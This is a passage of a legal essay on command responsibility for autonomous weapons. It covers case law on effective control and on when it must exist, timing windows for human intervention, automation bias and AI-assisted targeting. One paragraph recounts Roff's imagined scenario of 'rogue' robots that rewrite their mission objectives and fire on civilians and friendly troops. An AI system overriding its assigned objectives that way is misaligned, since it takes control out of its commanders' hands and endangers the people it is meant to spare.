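The argument therefore depends on the third premise. A commander who cannot punish a drone may still be able to prevent its attack by recalling it or never launching it. Spadaro needs to show that this ability is not enough on its own for effective control, and little case law supports that claim.

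### "Prevent and punish" or "prevent or punish"

Spadaro's conclusion follows easily from the Čelebići trial judges' wording, "prevent and punish", because no commander can do both to a machine. Her conclusion is harder to defend under the appeals judges' wording, which uses "or" instead of "and". They chose "or" deliberately, since elsewhere in the same judgment they described a superior as someone who can prevent subordinates from committing crimes or punish them afterwards.

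Later judges mostly kept the "or". Extracts compiled by the Case Matrix Network, which collects international criminal case law, include a 2014 appeal judgment in which the Rwanda tribunal called the "prevent or punish" test settled. But the ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 used "and" to describe the general concept, then switched to "or" for the Rome Statute. The ICTY's appeals judges used both words in a single paragraph of their judgment on the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović. A commander who can prevent crimes by human subordinates can usually punish them too. Judges have therefore had little reason to choose the word carefully, and it would be unwise to decide the question of machines on that word alone.

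The case of Momčilo Perišić, who had been chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, offers firmer support. Prosecutors charged him with failing to punish the people responsible for crimes in Zagreb, but did not pursue a charge of failing to prevent those crimes. Perišić argued that they had thereby conceded that he lacked effective control. The ICTY's appeals judges disagreed, holding in paragraph 88 of their 2013 judgment that the duties to prevent and to punish are distinct, and that prosecutors may be able to prove effective control without showing that the accused could have prevented the crime.

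The judges in Perišić's case accepted that someone might have effective control through the ability to punish alone. The drone commander is in the reverse position, able to prevent crimes but not to punish them. If the two abilities are alternatives, as the "or" in "prevent or punish" suggests, either should be enough. That inference is reasonable, but the judges did not draw it, and they did not have to consider a subordinate whom nobody could ever punish.

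The power to discipline someone normally comes with authority over that person, while the power to stop someone may come only from being stronger or standing in the right place. A court might therefore accept the ability to punish as evidence of a superior's position more readily than the ability to prevent. If a commander can only prevent, the court has reason to look for further evidence of authority, but not to require that the commander also be able to punish.

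### Whether reprogramming represses a crime

Buchan and Tsagourias answer the argument from punishment differently. The Rome Statute refers to repressing crimes rather than punishing perpetrators, and the Bemba trial judges explained "repress" with ordinary words such as "restrain" and "subdue". On this reading, a commander can repress a weapon's crimes by having a programmer correct the fault or by withdrawing the weapon until it is safe to use.

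This works well for an attack in progress, since a commander who shuts down the drones after the first truck explodes has literally restrained them. It works less well once the attack is over, because correcting the software then does nothing about the deaths already caused and only makes another attack less likely. Spadaro discusses the same steps, including reprogramming a weapon and ordering it out of service, under the duty to prevent further crimes, which seems the better description.

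A commander can also report the strike, which under the Blaškić ruling may be enough to show material ability. But investigators who received the report would look for a person to prosecute. They might find an operator who had ignored a warning, and then the relevant power would be the commander's power over people. If they found nobody, the report could still lead to a safer weapon, which is again prevention.

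The claim about repression therefore adds little to the argument from the commander's ability to prevent crimes. It also does not help if a court insists on the ability to punish, since a software update is not a punishment. The better answer to Spadaro is that the appeals judges do not seem to require the ability both to prevent and to punish.

### Why the ability to stop someone does not make a superior

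Even if the argument from punishment fails, the ability to prevent an attack does not by itself make someone a superior. The appeals judges in Čelebići called the material power to prevent or punish a "minimum requirement" for a superior-subordinate relationship. They also required the superior to be senior in some hierarchy, so a guard who is strong enough to stop another guard of equal rank is not that guard's superior.

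In Halilović, the ICTY's appeals judges said that a person may have the material ability to prevent and punish crimes without being a superior in the relevant sense. A police officer, for example, can stop and arrest a burglar, but the burglar is not the officer's subordinate.

The Rwanda tribunal stated the rule most firmly in the case of Augustin Bizimungu, the army's chief of staff during part of the 1994 genocide. Interahamwe militia members had attacked people at places including a nursing school and a stadium. The appeals judges held in their 2014 judgment (para. 133) that the ability to prevent or punish crimes amounts to effective control only if it rests on a "pre-existing superior-subordinate relationship".

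The trial judges had never expressly found such a relationship between Bizimungu and the militia. The appeals judges decided that the trial judges had found one implicitly, based on the same evidence they had used to find effective control. This makes the rule look less demanding, because in practice evidence of orders and obedience may prove the hierarchy as well as the control.

Buchan and Tsagourias could use this to defend their position. The commander's power over the drones comes from a position in the armed forces, unlike the power of the stronger guard or of an enemy gunner who happens to have the drones in range. The commander's power also exists before the attack. If the hierarchy requirement is meant only to exclude bystanders and equals, it does not exclude the commander who launched the drones.

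But the judges were describing a hierarchy of people. A drone may appear on a unit's equipment list, but it has no place in the chain of command and owes no one obedience. Calling the commander "senior" to it stretches the word a long way. This objection is stronger than the argument from punishment because it applies even if the commander can prevent the attack. Better technology would not necessarily solve the legal problem, since a perfect recall button would give the commander more power over the drone without making it a subordinate.

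Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that command responsibility and other forms of liability must evolve to deal with autonomous warfare. Spadaro says a new treaty, an amendment to the Rome Statute or changes in state practice could extend the doctrine to machines, but she doubts that any of these is a good idea. She fears that a commander nominally in charge of a weapon would then be liable as a superior for mere negligence whenever nobody else was to blame.

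### Whose act is the attack?

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, suggests a way to avoid the dispute about machine subordinates. She argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon for an attack carries out that attack, even if the software selects the target. If a fault sends the weapon towards civilians, the attack is still the user's act, just as it would be if a conventional missile malfunctioned. The difficult question is whether the user had the state of mind that the crime requires.

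Gaeta compares this with a 2019 accident near Los Angeles, in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. The software had been steering, but the driver was still supposed to pay attention. The comparison is imperfect, because some autonomous weapons have no one in the driver's position, but it shows that a machine can play a part in an event without counting as the one who acted.

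If Gaeta is right, every attack with an autonomous weapon has a human author. If that person is the commander, the natural charge is committing the crime, and command responsibility is unnecessary. If that person is an operator, the commander may be the operator's superior, and command responsibility applies in the usual way, without treating the weapon as a soldier.

### Control over the people who operate the weapon

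Buchan and Tsagourias agree with Spadaro that command responsibility can apply when soldiers commit war crimes with autonomous weapons and their commander fails to prevent or punish those crimes. A drone operator belongs to a unit, takes orders and can face a court martial, so all the Bemba indicators that concern soldiers, including the powers to promote and discipline, make sense when applied to the operator.

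The case law is also flexible about how a unit is organised. According to judgments in the Case Matrix Network's collection, a superior may be a colonel, a corporal or somebody with no rank who commands a small group. Temporary command can be enough, so a commander who borrows a drone crew for one afternoon may be its superior for that afternoon. The order may reach the crew through other officers, and more than one of those officers may be liable. Prosecutors do not have to name the operator who launched the drone if they can show the operator belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

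Power over an operator's career is not enough by itself, however. Perišić could influence members of a Yugoslav army personnel centre who were serving with the Bosnian Serb army by ending their contracts, suspending their salaries or verifying their promotions. But he could not give them binding orders and had only a secondary role in disciplining them, so the trial judges doubted that he had effective control. An official who pays a drone crew but cannot order it to stop flying would be in a similar position.

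A commander who does have authority over the crew may have effective control over the operator even without any control over the drones in flight, because the test is whether the commander can "prevent or punish". If the drones destroy the convoy within a second of identifying it, neither the commander nor the operator can stop them in time, but the commander can still discipline the operator or report the operator for investigation.

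The prosecution's main difficulty is then to show that the operator committed a crime, which Spadaro argues requires the necessary state of mind. If the weapon's autonomy prevented the operator from knowing what it would attack, the operator may not have committed a crime, in which case the superior would not be liable. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) adds that errors with these weapons are likely to come from several linked mistakes by people and machines, which would make it harder to single out one operator.

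Buchan and Tsagourias think that a commander can be liable for a subordinate's wrongful act even if the subordinate had no guilty mind. In their example, a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians has a defence, but the commander who failed to stop the killing does not. Spadaro replies that such defences are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Her reply is convincing for machines, but less so when a human operator acts by mistake. If an officer knows that targeting software is faulty and lets an unsuspecting crew use it, the case for liability is not obviously weaker than in Buchan and Tsagourias's example.

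Spadaro points out that after a first malfunction, the operator and the commander are both on notice that the weapon may attack civilians again. The commander can demand reports on later strikes, train the crew to recognise the fault and deactivate the weapon, restrict where they use it, or order them to stop using it until it is repaired. If the crew keeps launching the drones knowing that they will hit civilians, and the commander knows this and does nothing, the commander will have little to gain from arguing that a drone cannot be a subordinate, because the crew members are subordinates and the commander could have stopped the launches by ordering them to keep the drones on the ground.

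## When the ability to prevent must exist

Before the drones take off, their commander can prevent any attack by keeping them on the ground. After launch, the commander can no longer control them if their radio link fails or if they never had one, and the civilian convoy may drive into the area an hour later. In that case, whether the commander had effective control depends on when the ability to prevent a crime must exist.

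The question of when a commander must be able to prevent a machine's crimes arises only if a court accepts that a machine can be a subordinate. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to recognise "digital subordinates". Courts would still have to decide when the commander must have had control, because a commander can lose control of any subordinate.

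### The rule on timing

In the ICC's 2009 decision confirming the charges against Bemba, the judges wrote that it is not enough to show effective control without specifying when it had to exist (para. 418). They noted that the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals required control at the time of the crime. They held that under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, a commander must have had control "at least when the crimes were about to be committed" (para. 419). The article refers to a failure to "exercise control properly", which suggested to the judges that the commander was already in control before the crimes.

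A minority of ICTY judges disagreed, and a trial chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone later sided with them. In their view, a superior needs control at the time of the alleged failure to prevent or punish, which may not be the time of the crime. The ICC judges mentioned this view but did not adopt it.

The disagreement matters most when a commander takes over a unit whose soldiers have already committed crimes. Under the majority's rule, the new commander is not liable for failing to punish them. The ICTY's appeals judges repeated this rule in the Perišić case, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces. The rule helps courts decide which of two commanders is answerable for the same soldiers. It gives them little guidance when a subordinate sets out and then passes beyond everyone's reach before committing the crime.

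That gap seldom matters with human soldiers. An officer who loses radio contact with a patrol for a day cannot prevent its crimes that day but can discipline the soldiers when they return, so few people would say the officer had stopped being their superior. Nobody can discipline a drone, so the case for control over it rests entirely on the ability to prevent, and it matters a great deal when that ability ended.

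### The argument that launch ends control

A defence lawyer could argue as follows:

1. A commander must have effective control when the crime is about to be committed.
2. A crime by an autonomous weapon is about to be committed only after launch, when the weapon closes in on its victims.
3. After launch, a commander has no control over a weapon that nobody can recall.
4. Therefore, the commander of such a weapon lacks effective control at the time the law requires it.

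Good authority supports the first premise, though the ICC judges were only deciding whether to send Bemba to trial, and the case did not involve a subordinate beyond anyone's reach. The minority view would defeat the argument, because the alleged failure would be the decision to launch, and the commander had complete power over the drones at that moment. But the accused could reply that the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, a principle the same ICC judges relied on when they interpreted another part of Article 28.

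The third premise is true of live control. A drone may still switch itself off at a boundary the commander set before launch, but the commander cannot respond to anything that has happened since. One of the Bemba indicators is the authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them at any moment. Without a working link, a commander can send a drone into combat but cannot withdraw it.

The second premise is the weakest, because the ICC judges did not explain how long before a crime it counts as "about to be committed." Comparing different weapons suggests that this period must sometimes include the launch.

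| Weapon | Time from release to harm | What the commander has settled at release | What the commander can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Seconds to a few minutes | Where it will land, within a margin of error | Almost nothing |
| Loitering munition whose link has failed | Minutes to hours | The area, the time limit and the type of target | Nothing through the weapon, but perhaps warn people or shoot it down |
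| Minefield | Days to decades | The place, but not the victims | Mark it, guard it or clear it |

An officer standing beside a gun can prevent the shelling of a village by stopping the crew as they prepare to fire. The crime is about to be committed at that point, and once the shell is fired, the officer cannot call it back. Even if a crew aims a missile at an apartment block an hour's flight away, the last chance to prevent the crime comes before launch.

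The minefield is at the other extreme. If a farmer steps on a mine ten years after soldiers laid it, it is hard to argue that a crime was about to be committed when they laid it. But a mine stays where it is, so the commander can fence off or clear the field for as long as the army holds the ground. A minefield is therefore a poor example of lost control until the army leaves.

With the loitering munition, a crime may or may not be imminent at launch. Suppose the commander knows that refugees are already on the only road through the area and that the software often mistakes trucks for tanks. An attack on the refugees is then nearly as imminent at launch as the shelling of the village. If the road is empty and the refugees set out an hour after launch, the commander has created a risk, but it is hard to say that a crime was about to be committed when the munition took off.

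On this reading, the exact time matters less than how much of the crime is already determined when the commander launches the weapon. The defence argument fails if harm was close to certain at launch and succeeds if it was a remote possibility. In the remote cases the prosecution would probably lose anyway, because it must also show that the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing crimes or "about to commit" them. The difficult cases are those in which the risk was well short of certainty but serious enough that a careful officer would not have launched.

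A charge of committing the crime directly is unlikely to succeed in these intermediate cases, at least at the ICC. In 2009 the court's judges held that its general rule on intent excludes recklessness, so the accused must know that the crime is virtually certain to follow. Prosecutors argued that Bemba knew from earlier operations what his troops would do in the Central African Republic. The judges were not convinced that he knew, when he sent them, that murder, rape and pillage were virtually certain, so they rejected the charge that he was a co-perpetrator. He stood trial as a commander instead. Prosecutors might want to charge the drones' commander on the same basis, but they would have to prove that the commander had effective control.

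### Stuxnet and the isolated network

The loss of contact with Stuxnet was predictable from the choice of target, whereas a broken radio link is usually an accident. Buchan and Tsagourias treat the worm as an example of a highly autonomous weapon, although nobody deployed it in an armed conflict. It entered the internal network at Natanz, probably on a compromised USB stick, and searched for the particular models of Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges. It then made the centrifuges spin too fast and for too long, and played back normal sensor readings it had recorded earlier so that the plant's staff would not notice anything wrong.

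The people who released Stuxnet had no live control over it inside the plant, but their pre-launch control was unusually precise. They could specify the make of equipment it would attack, a much narrower target profile than "military vehicle". People can therefore have precise pre-launch control over a weapon without any live control, and such a weapon may be safer for civilians than a badly programmed drone with a working recall button.

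Suppose an army at war released a similar worm into an isolated military network, and the worm disabled the controllers of a civilian water plant connected to the same network. Buchan and Tsagourias, who doubt that a commander would have effective control over such a weapon, suggest that the commander may have to warn the opposing party that the worm is on its network. A warning might well save the water plant, but it would also reveal the operation, so few commanders would want to give one. The warning would work by alerting the opponent's engineers, so a commander could have the ability to prevent the damage without having control over the worm.

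They also discuss the logic bomb, hidden code that triggers when certain conditions are met. They think that if one commander plants a logic bomb and another takes over before it triggers, the new commander must try to stop it once aware of what it will do. This fits the ICC's rule, since the new commander may have control when the crime is about to be committed. The commander who planted the code may have no control by then and could escape command responsibility, although a prosecutor might still charge that person with committing the crime.

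### Whether the test rewards losing control

*Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Roff 2011) imagines an American assault in 2034 in which several "rogue" robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. Observers then call for war crimes trials. But in a 2014 book chapter, *Killing in War*, Roff argues that the requirement of effective control would clear the leaders in such a case, because they could not control the machines.

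Crootof (2016) reports in *War Torts* that several critics, including Roff, see this as a "legal loophole" that lets commanders authorise force without taking responsibility for it. Suppose one commander buys drones with a recall button, another buys a cheaper model without one, and both fleets attack civilians. If the first commander had time to press the button and did not, that commander may go to prison, while the second may be acquitted because there was no button to press, despite having chosen the more dangerous weapon.

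The doctrine of command responsibility already gave commanders an incentive to prefer less controllable subordinates before anyone applied it to machines. Hadžihasanović was not liable for the El Mujahedin detachment because he could not control it, and a more disciplined unit would have left him worse off in court. The incentive is probably stronger with weapons than with people, because an army chooses which drones to buy, while generals often have to work with the allies they can get.

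Armies have their own reasons to want control, since an unpredictable weapon endangers the side that uses it. Crootof gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret originally designed to fire autonomously, whose manufacturer added two levels of human oversight because customers asked for them. This is reassuring about stationary guns, which are easy to connect to an operator. But where the enemy jams every signal, an army may prefer a drone that doesn't need a link, and the law would then give its commander no reason to avoid using it.

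Direct liability for recklessness also narrows the loophole. Crootof thinks that a person is directly liable for a war crime if they recklessly send a weapon into a city when the weapon cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. This view relies on ICTY case law and the official commentary to Additional Protocol I, both of which treat recklessness as sufficient. The ICC's 2009 decision excluded recklessness from the court's general rule on intent, so the loophole is wider at the ICC than it was at the ICTY.

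Crootof argues that nobody should be criminally liable for an attack that no human intended or recklessly risked, and that judges should not close the rest of the gap by convicting people who were merely careless. According to *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller disputes the accountability gap itself by comparing mistakes made with autonomous weapons to human mistakes. Both positions are reasonable about honest errors, but they are little help with the commander who deliberately chose drones without a recall button to avoid being held responsible for them.

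### The decision to launch as an exercise of control

The most promising reply is that a commander exercises control by deciding whether to launch. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that the responsibility gap depends on the mistaken assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. This argument concerns moral responsibility, so a criminal court would need legal authority to reach the same conclusion.

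The case law supports the reply, but only indirectly. The trial judges in Bemba's case listed measures that a commander may have to take to prevent crimes, and Buchan and Tsagourias apply the list to autonomous weapons. The measures include postponing operations and conducting them in a way that lowers the risk of particular crimes. A commander takes such measures before the crime, often well before. The support is indirect because the list concerns what a superior must do once a court has found effective control.

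A drone that is never deployed cannot attack a convoy, so a commander's power to withhold it is a real ability to prevent the crime, as the Čelebići test requires. The Hadžihasanović judgment seems to conflict with this, since the appeals judges refused to infer control from the corps' choice to use the detachment. But the detachment could have abducted civilians whether or not the corps used it in battle, so leaving it out of an operation would not necessarily have prevented the abductions.

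The requirement would still exclude some people, despite the objection that it is too easy to meet because everyone who launches a weapon could have declined to. A lieutenant who launches on a general's direct order may have no practical power to refuse or to change the settings, and an engineer who advised on the launch may have had only influence. For the officer who made the decision, effective control would be easy to prove, and the main questions at trial would be what the officer knew and which precautions the officer took. That seems a sensible result, but no court has yet held that an ability to prevent crimes that ends at launch is enough.

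If Gaeta is right that the user of a weapon carries out the attack, prosecutors would most naturally charge the officer who launches the drones with committing the crime. Command responsibility fits better when a subordinate officer launches them and a superior who could have forbidden the launch does nothing.

### Incapacity that the commander chose

Another reply is that commanders should not benefit from an inability they brought on themselves. If an officer orders the radio receivers removed from a fleet of drones, it would be strange for the officer to plead afterwards that nobody could call the drones back.

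A similar idea appears in Article 31 of the Rome Statute, which denies the defence of intoxication to people who got drunk voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime in that state. The comparison with the drones is imperfect because the intoxication rule removes a defence, whereas effective control is an element the prosecution must prove. A court cannot treat a missing element as present just because the accused is to blame for its absence.

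The trial judges in Hadžihasanović's case came close to this reply when they said that his corps had accepted responsibility by choosing to use the detachment, but they were overruled on appeal. Buchan and Tsagourias say that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon when they have no control over it, but they are discussing what a commander should have known, not whether the commander had control. As a rule about control, the reply is best treated as a proposal to change the law.

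A rule that blames officers for giving up control would also need limits. Crootof notes that autonomous weapons are harder to jam or take over than remotely operated ones, so an officer may have a good reason for choosing a drone that accepts no signals. If the rule always treated that choice as blameworthy, it would punish officers for protecting their weapons from hackers. A fairer rule would apply only when the officer gave up control despite knowing of a serious risk to civilians. That is close to recklessness, and legislators might do better to make reckless attacks a separate crime.

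### The duty that continues after launch

Buchan and Tsagourias also maintain that a commander's duty to control a weapon continues once the weapon is in the field. The ICC's 2009 decision supports this view of the duty, since it recognised duties that arise before, during and after a crime.

But if the commander lost control of the drones at launch, a continuing duty does not restore it. The same judges wrote that a person must have effective control before they can fail to exercise it properly.

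The continuing duty matters when the commander still has some options. The radio link may come back, or there may be time to send a patrol to stop the convoy. The duty matters even more before the next launch, when the commander again has full power over the drones. The ICC judges observed that failing to punish past crimes is likely to increase the risk of new ones. Failing to repair a faulty drone is likely to have the same effect.

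### What limits set before launch can prevent

If the decision to launch counts as control, a court will want to know what the commander could have prevented by launching differently. Limiting the mission's duration can considerably reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the drones' search area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one will enter is about 86 percent during a four-hour mission and about 22 percent during a thirty-minute mission. Shrinking the search area has a similar effect if the smaller area excludes the roads.

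These numbers are invented, but they show how such limits could matter in court. The ICC's 2009 decision requires a causal link between a commander's failure to prevent crimes and the crimes. The judges thought it impractical to predict exactly what would have happened if the commander had acted properly, so they required proof only that the failure increased the risk of the crimes. An officer who chose four hours when thirty minutes would have been enough has increased that risk considerably.

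A limit on the type of target is less dependable than a boundary or a timer because the weapon's own software applies it, and in the convoy example that software mistook the trucks for military vehicles. A boundary or a timer works even when the software misidentifies a target. But neither can protect civilians who enter the permitted area at the permitted time, and a 22 percent risk is still high if a mistake could kill forty people.

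Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) builds on area and time limits. Approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator who is not overloaded, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming there often cuts the link before impact. Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify each by risk, and load the map into the weapon before launch. A drone could attack a defined class of target on its own in a cell without civilians or friendly troops, but would face stricter limits near a hospital. When its time window ended or it crossed a boundary, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

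The drone can apply these limits without a link by using an onboard clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. These estimates drift, so Carey would not certify a drone for a cell where the likely error is too large. The more serious weakness is that the map may go out of date. If a cell was empty when an officer classified it and a refugee column arrives twenty minutes later, a drone that nobody can contact will still treat it as empty. Carey acknowledges that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work".

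*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a written instruction called an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would prepare by working with the weapon in exercises and simulations, which could slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones so that people can follow them. They would then authorise the weapon's future actions while they still have time to think. Devitt does not specify which limits a directive should contain. A commander's directive would also mostly impose risks on other people, whereas patients accept risks to themselves, which weakens the medical comparison.

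A directive or a map of cells would record who chose the limits, when, and on what information. This could help prove what a commander knew and which precautions were available, but it would not give the commander new power after launch. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that as human intervention becomes less feasible, responsibility "shifts upstream" into rules of engagement, operational constraints and the decision to authorise an attack. Filler compares this to the US Navy's rule that a captain is responsible for a collision while she is asleep. The navy can relieve that captain of command because she was in charge of the ship. To convict a drone commander as a superior, a criminal court would also have to find that the power to set the limits was effective control and that it existed late enough to meet the legal test.

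## Weapons that act faster than people can intervene

A commander with a working radio link can call drones back after launch, but only if the order reaches them before they strike. Some weapons finish an attack within seconds. Even with live video, a clear line to the operator and a stop button, their commander may be unable to save a civilian convoy because the weapon hits it before anyone can press the button.

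### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first usable sign that an attack is going wrong and the last moment someone can stop it. Within that time, someone must notice the sign, understand what it means, decide to stop the attack and send the command, and the weapon must carry it out.

Suppose a symbol on the operator's screen shows that a drone has selected the first truck in the convoy, and the drone will destroy the truck 8 seconds later. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the symbol and 5 seconds to understand that the truck is carrying civilians and decide to stop the attack. The command takes 1 second to send, and the drone takes half a second to obey:

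3 + 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 seconds

The command takes effect 1.5 seconds after the truck has exploded. Even an instant radio link would not solve the problem, because the other steps take 8.5 seconds. An alarm that cut the time to notice from 3 seconds to 1 would reduce the total to 7.5 seconds, which is just fast enough.

These numbers are invented, and real cases could easily be worse. If the drone cannot break off its dive in the last 2 seconds, the window shrinks from 8 seconds to 6. If the picture is too poor to show who is in the truck, there is no usable sign and therefore no window, however slowly the drone flies. Asking the commander for permission to abort also takes time, which the commander can save by authorising operators in advance to abort attacks themselves.

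People's response times also vary. If they are normally distributed with a mean of 9.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the operator will beat the 8-second deadline about 23 percent of the time. No court has said how likely success must be before it counts as a material ability. A prosecutor who has to prove control beyond reasonable doubt would probably fail if the operator had only a one in four chance of intervening in time.

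### What a stop button proves

An army manual that allows the commander to halt any attack, and a console button for doing so, are evidence of formal authority. In a 2013 judgment in the Case Matrix Network's collection, ICTY judges trying the Bosnian Croat leader Jadranko Prlić held that the power to give orders is not enough, and that a court must also establish that subordinates actually followed them. A drone cannot follow an order to stop if it explodes before the order arrives.

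A court could treat a stop button as it treats rank, as a reason to suspect control that other evidence may rebut. The best evidence would probably come from exercises. If operators stopped 19 out of 20 simulated attacks on the wrong target, the button gave the commander a real ability to prevent such attacks. A commander whose operators stopped only 1 in 20 lacked that ability, and would have known this after reading the test results.

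However, the operator could press the button without understanding the situation. Without the 5 seconds for understanding and deciding, the total falls to 4.5 seconds, well within the window. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the commander was able to stop the attack. But command responsibility also requires knowledge, and an operator who reacts to the symbol alone does not know whether the truck is carrying soldiers or families, so the commander's defence would be lack of notice rather than lack of control.

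That defence would be weaker if the commander had reason to distrust the software. A commander who knew that the software often mistook trucks for tanks could have told operators to abort whenever it selected a truck. Such an order would prevent some lawful attacks, but it would make the 4.5-second response useful.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can engage aircraft and missiles largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

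ARI, an American advocacy group, discusses both incidents in an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons, drawing on a 2017 study by John Hawley. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the British military inquiry found that the operator had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If the inquiry was right, lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because a minute is about six times as long as a 9.5-second response.

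The inquiry also criticised the crew's preparation. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust its software, and it recommended that operators be more involved.

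The second shootdown happened after the US Army had tried to restore human control. Units were keeping their launchers on standby, so someone had to take a deliberate step before a missile could fire. According to ARI, a tactical director ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, but this allowed the system to fire automatically, and it did. Hawley wrote that the director "either did not know that, or he did not remember".

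The director could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby, but he apparently did not understand what his order would do. An extra human step therefore protects people only if the person taking it knows what happens next. The dead were friendly aircrew rather than civilians, so the incidents are evidence about human supervision, not precedents on command responsibility.

### How quickly and accurately people override machines

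Experiments help to show whether 5 seconds is long enough to understand an attack and decide to stop it. ARI reports that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about 7. One of its two sources is a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter.

In that study, 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed the cars they remembered on a plan of the road. Their errors in the number and position of cars stopped falling somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The result is less reassuring than ARI's summary suggests, especially for an operator who has to judge how a convoy is moving.

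The study is also only indirect evidence of how long people would take to contradict a machine and stop an attack. It measured how long people take to grasp a scene. The participants did not have to override anything, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

Holbrook and colleagues studied disagreement with a machine more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulation decided whether targets were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. In both experiments, participants still reversed their judgement in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their performance became substantially worse.

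Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. ARI cites research finding that it grows stronger as people have less time, so the steps in the intervention window affect each other. An operator who saves 2 seconds by hurrying through the understanding step may become more likely to accept a wrong target.

The chance of a successful intervention depends on both speed and judgement. If an operator has a 90 percent chance of responding in time, but would recognise and reject only 40 percent of wrong targets, the chance of stopping a wrongful attack is 36 percent. Failing to stop an attack because one trusted the machine is closer to what command responsibility is meant to punish than failing for lack of time, because someone who had time had the ability to intervene and did not use it.

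The commander's position is a little more complicated when a subordinate was the one who trusted the machine. A commander who knows that the crew approves everything the software suggests can retrain or replace them, or give them longer to decide. If the commander does none of this, the crew's automation bias is a poor excuse for the commander.

### Approval times in AI-supported targeting

*+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024, reported that Israeli operators in Gaza took about 20 seconds to approve each AI-generated target. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor*, operators in practice only confirmed that the target was male.

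The Israeli military disputes this account. It called the figures "baseless in fact" and described the Lavender system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion. The 20-second figure is therefore a serious allegation by insiders rather than a measurement.

The Cove illustrates the pressure with a fictional case from 2026. An ally's AI system sends an Australian officer a target recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and a legal adviser has 30 of those seconds to advise. The ally's analysts spent sixteen hours studying the target, but the officer has never met them and cannot fully audit their system.

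Ninety seconds is almost ten times as long as the response in the drone example, but the more important difference is what happens if the officer does nothing. A weapon that needs approval will not fire when time runs out, so inaction prevents a mistaken strike, whereas a weapon that needs no approval will continue its attack. A short deadline therefore deprives a supervisor of the ability to prevent an attack only when the weapon needs no approval. When approval is required, the deadline creates pressure to approve a target without checking it properly.

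The deadline for approving a strike is usually somebody's choice. A fleeting target may impose one, but commanders also set quotas, staffing levels and procedures. Project Ploughshares describes Russia's Svod, a system that combines information from drones and other sensors, as an attempt to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. If a commander could have given operators five minutes instead of 20 seconds, the rushed approvals are no evidence that the commander lacked control, and may well be evidence that the commander failed to use it.

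The Cove suggests requiring a second officer to approve AI-recommended strikes above a certain level of risk, with a limit on the added delay. It also suggests that legal advisers ask commanders what they would want to know if they had ten more seconds. A commander who has a good answer probably should not approve the strike yet.

### One strike and a series of strikes

A commander who cannot stop the first strike may still have time to stop later ones. Suppose the drones destroy the first truck after 8 seconds and another every 10 seconds after that. If the operator needs 90 seconds to realise what is happening, consult the commander and halt the drones, nine trucks are lost, the last of them at 88 seconds. The tenth, which the drones would have destroyed at 98 seconds, survives.

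After the first explosion, the commander may also learn who is in the convoy. People climbing out of the second truck may plainly be civilians, or somebody may radio that the convoy is carrying refugees. The commander then has notice of the crime and some time to prevent more of it. A court would have to consider each strike separately and decide whether the commander could have stopped it.

This distinction makes command responsibility more useful for fast weapons than it appears from a single engagement. However, the distinction does not help if all the drones strike at once, and a person supervising many drones may take longer to notice that one has gone wrong.

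### Strugar and the shelling of Dubrovnik

In *Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2005), the ICTY had to assess a commander's power to halt a long attack. Strugar, a general in the Yugoslav army (JNA), commanded its forces around the Croatian city of Dubrovnik. On 6 December 1991 those forces tried to capture Mount Srđ, the last Croatian position on the heights above the city. Fewer than 40 soldiers made the assault, supported by tanks and artillery.

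The artillery also fired on Dubrovnik, including its medieval Old Town. The shelling began before 6 a.m. and had largely stopped by a little after 4:30 p.m. Some of the fire at the wider city targeted Croatian military positions, but the judges found that none of the fire at the Old Town did. They described the shelling of the Old Town as deliberate, widespread and indiscriminate.

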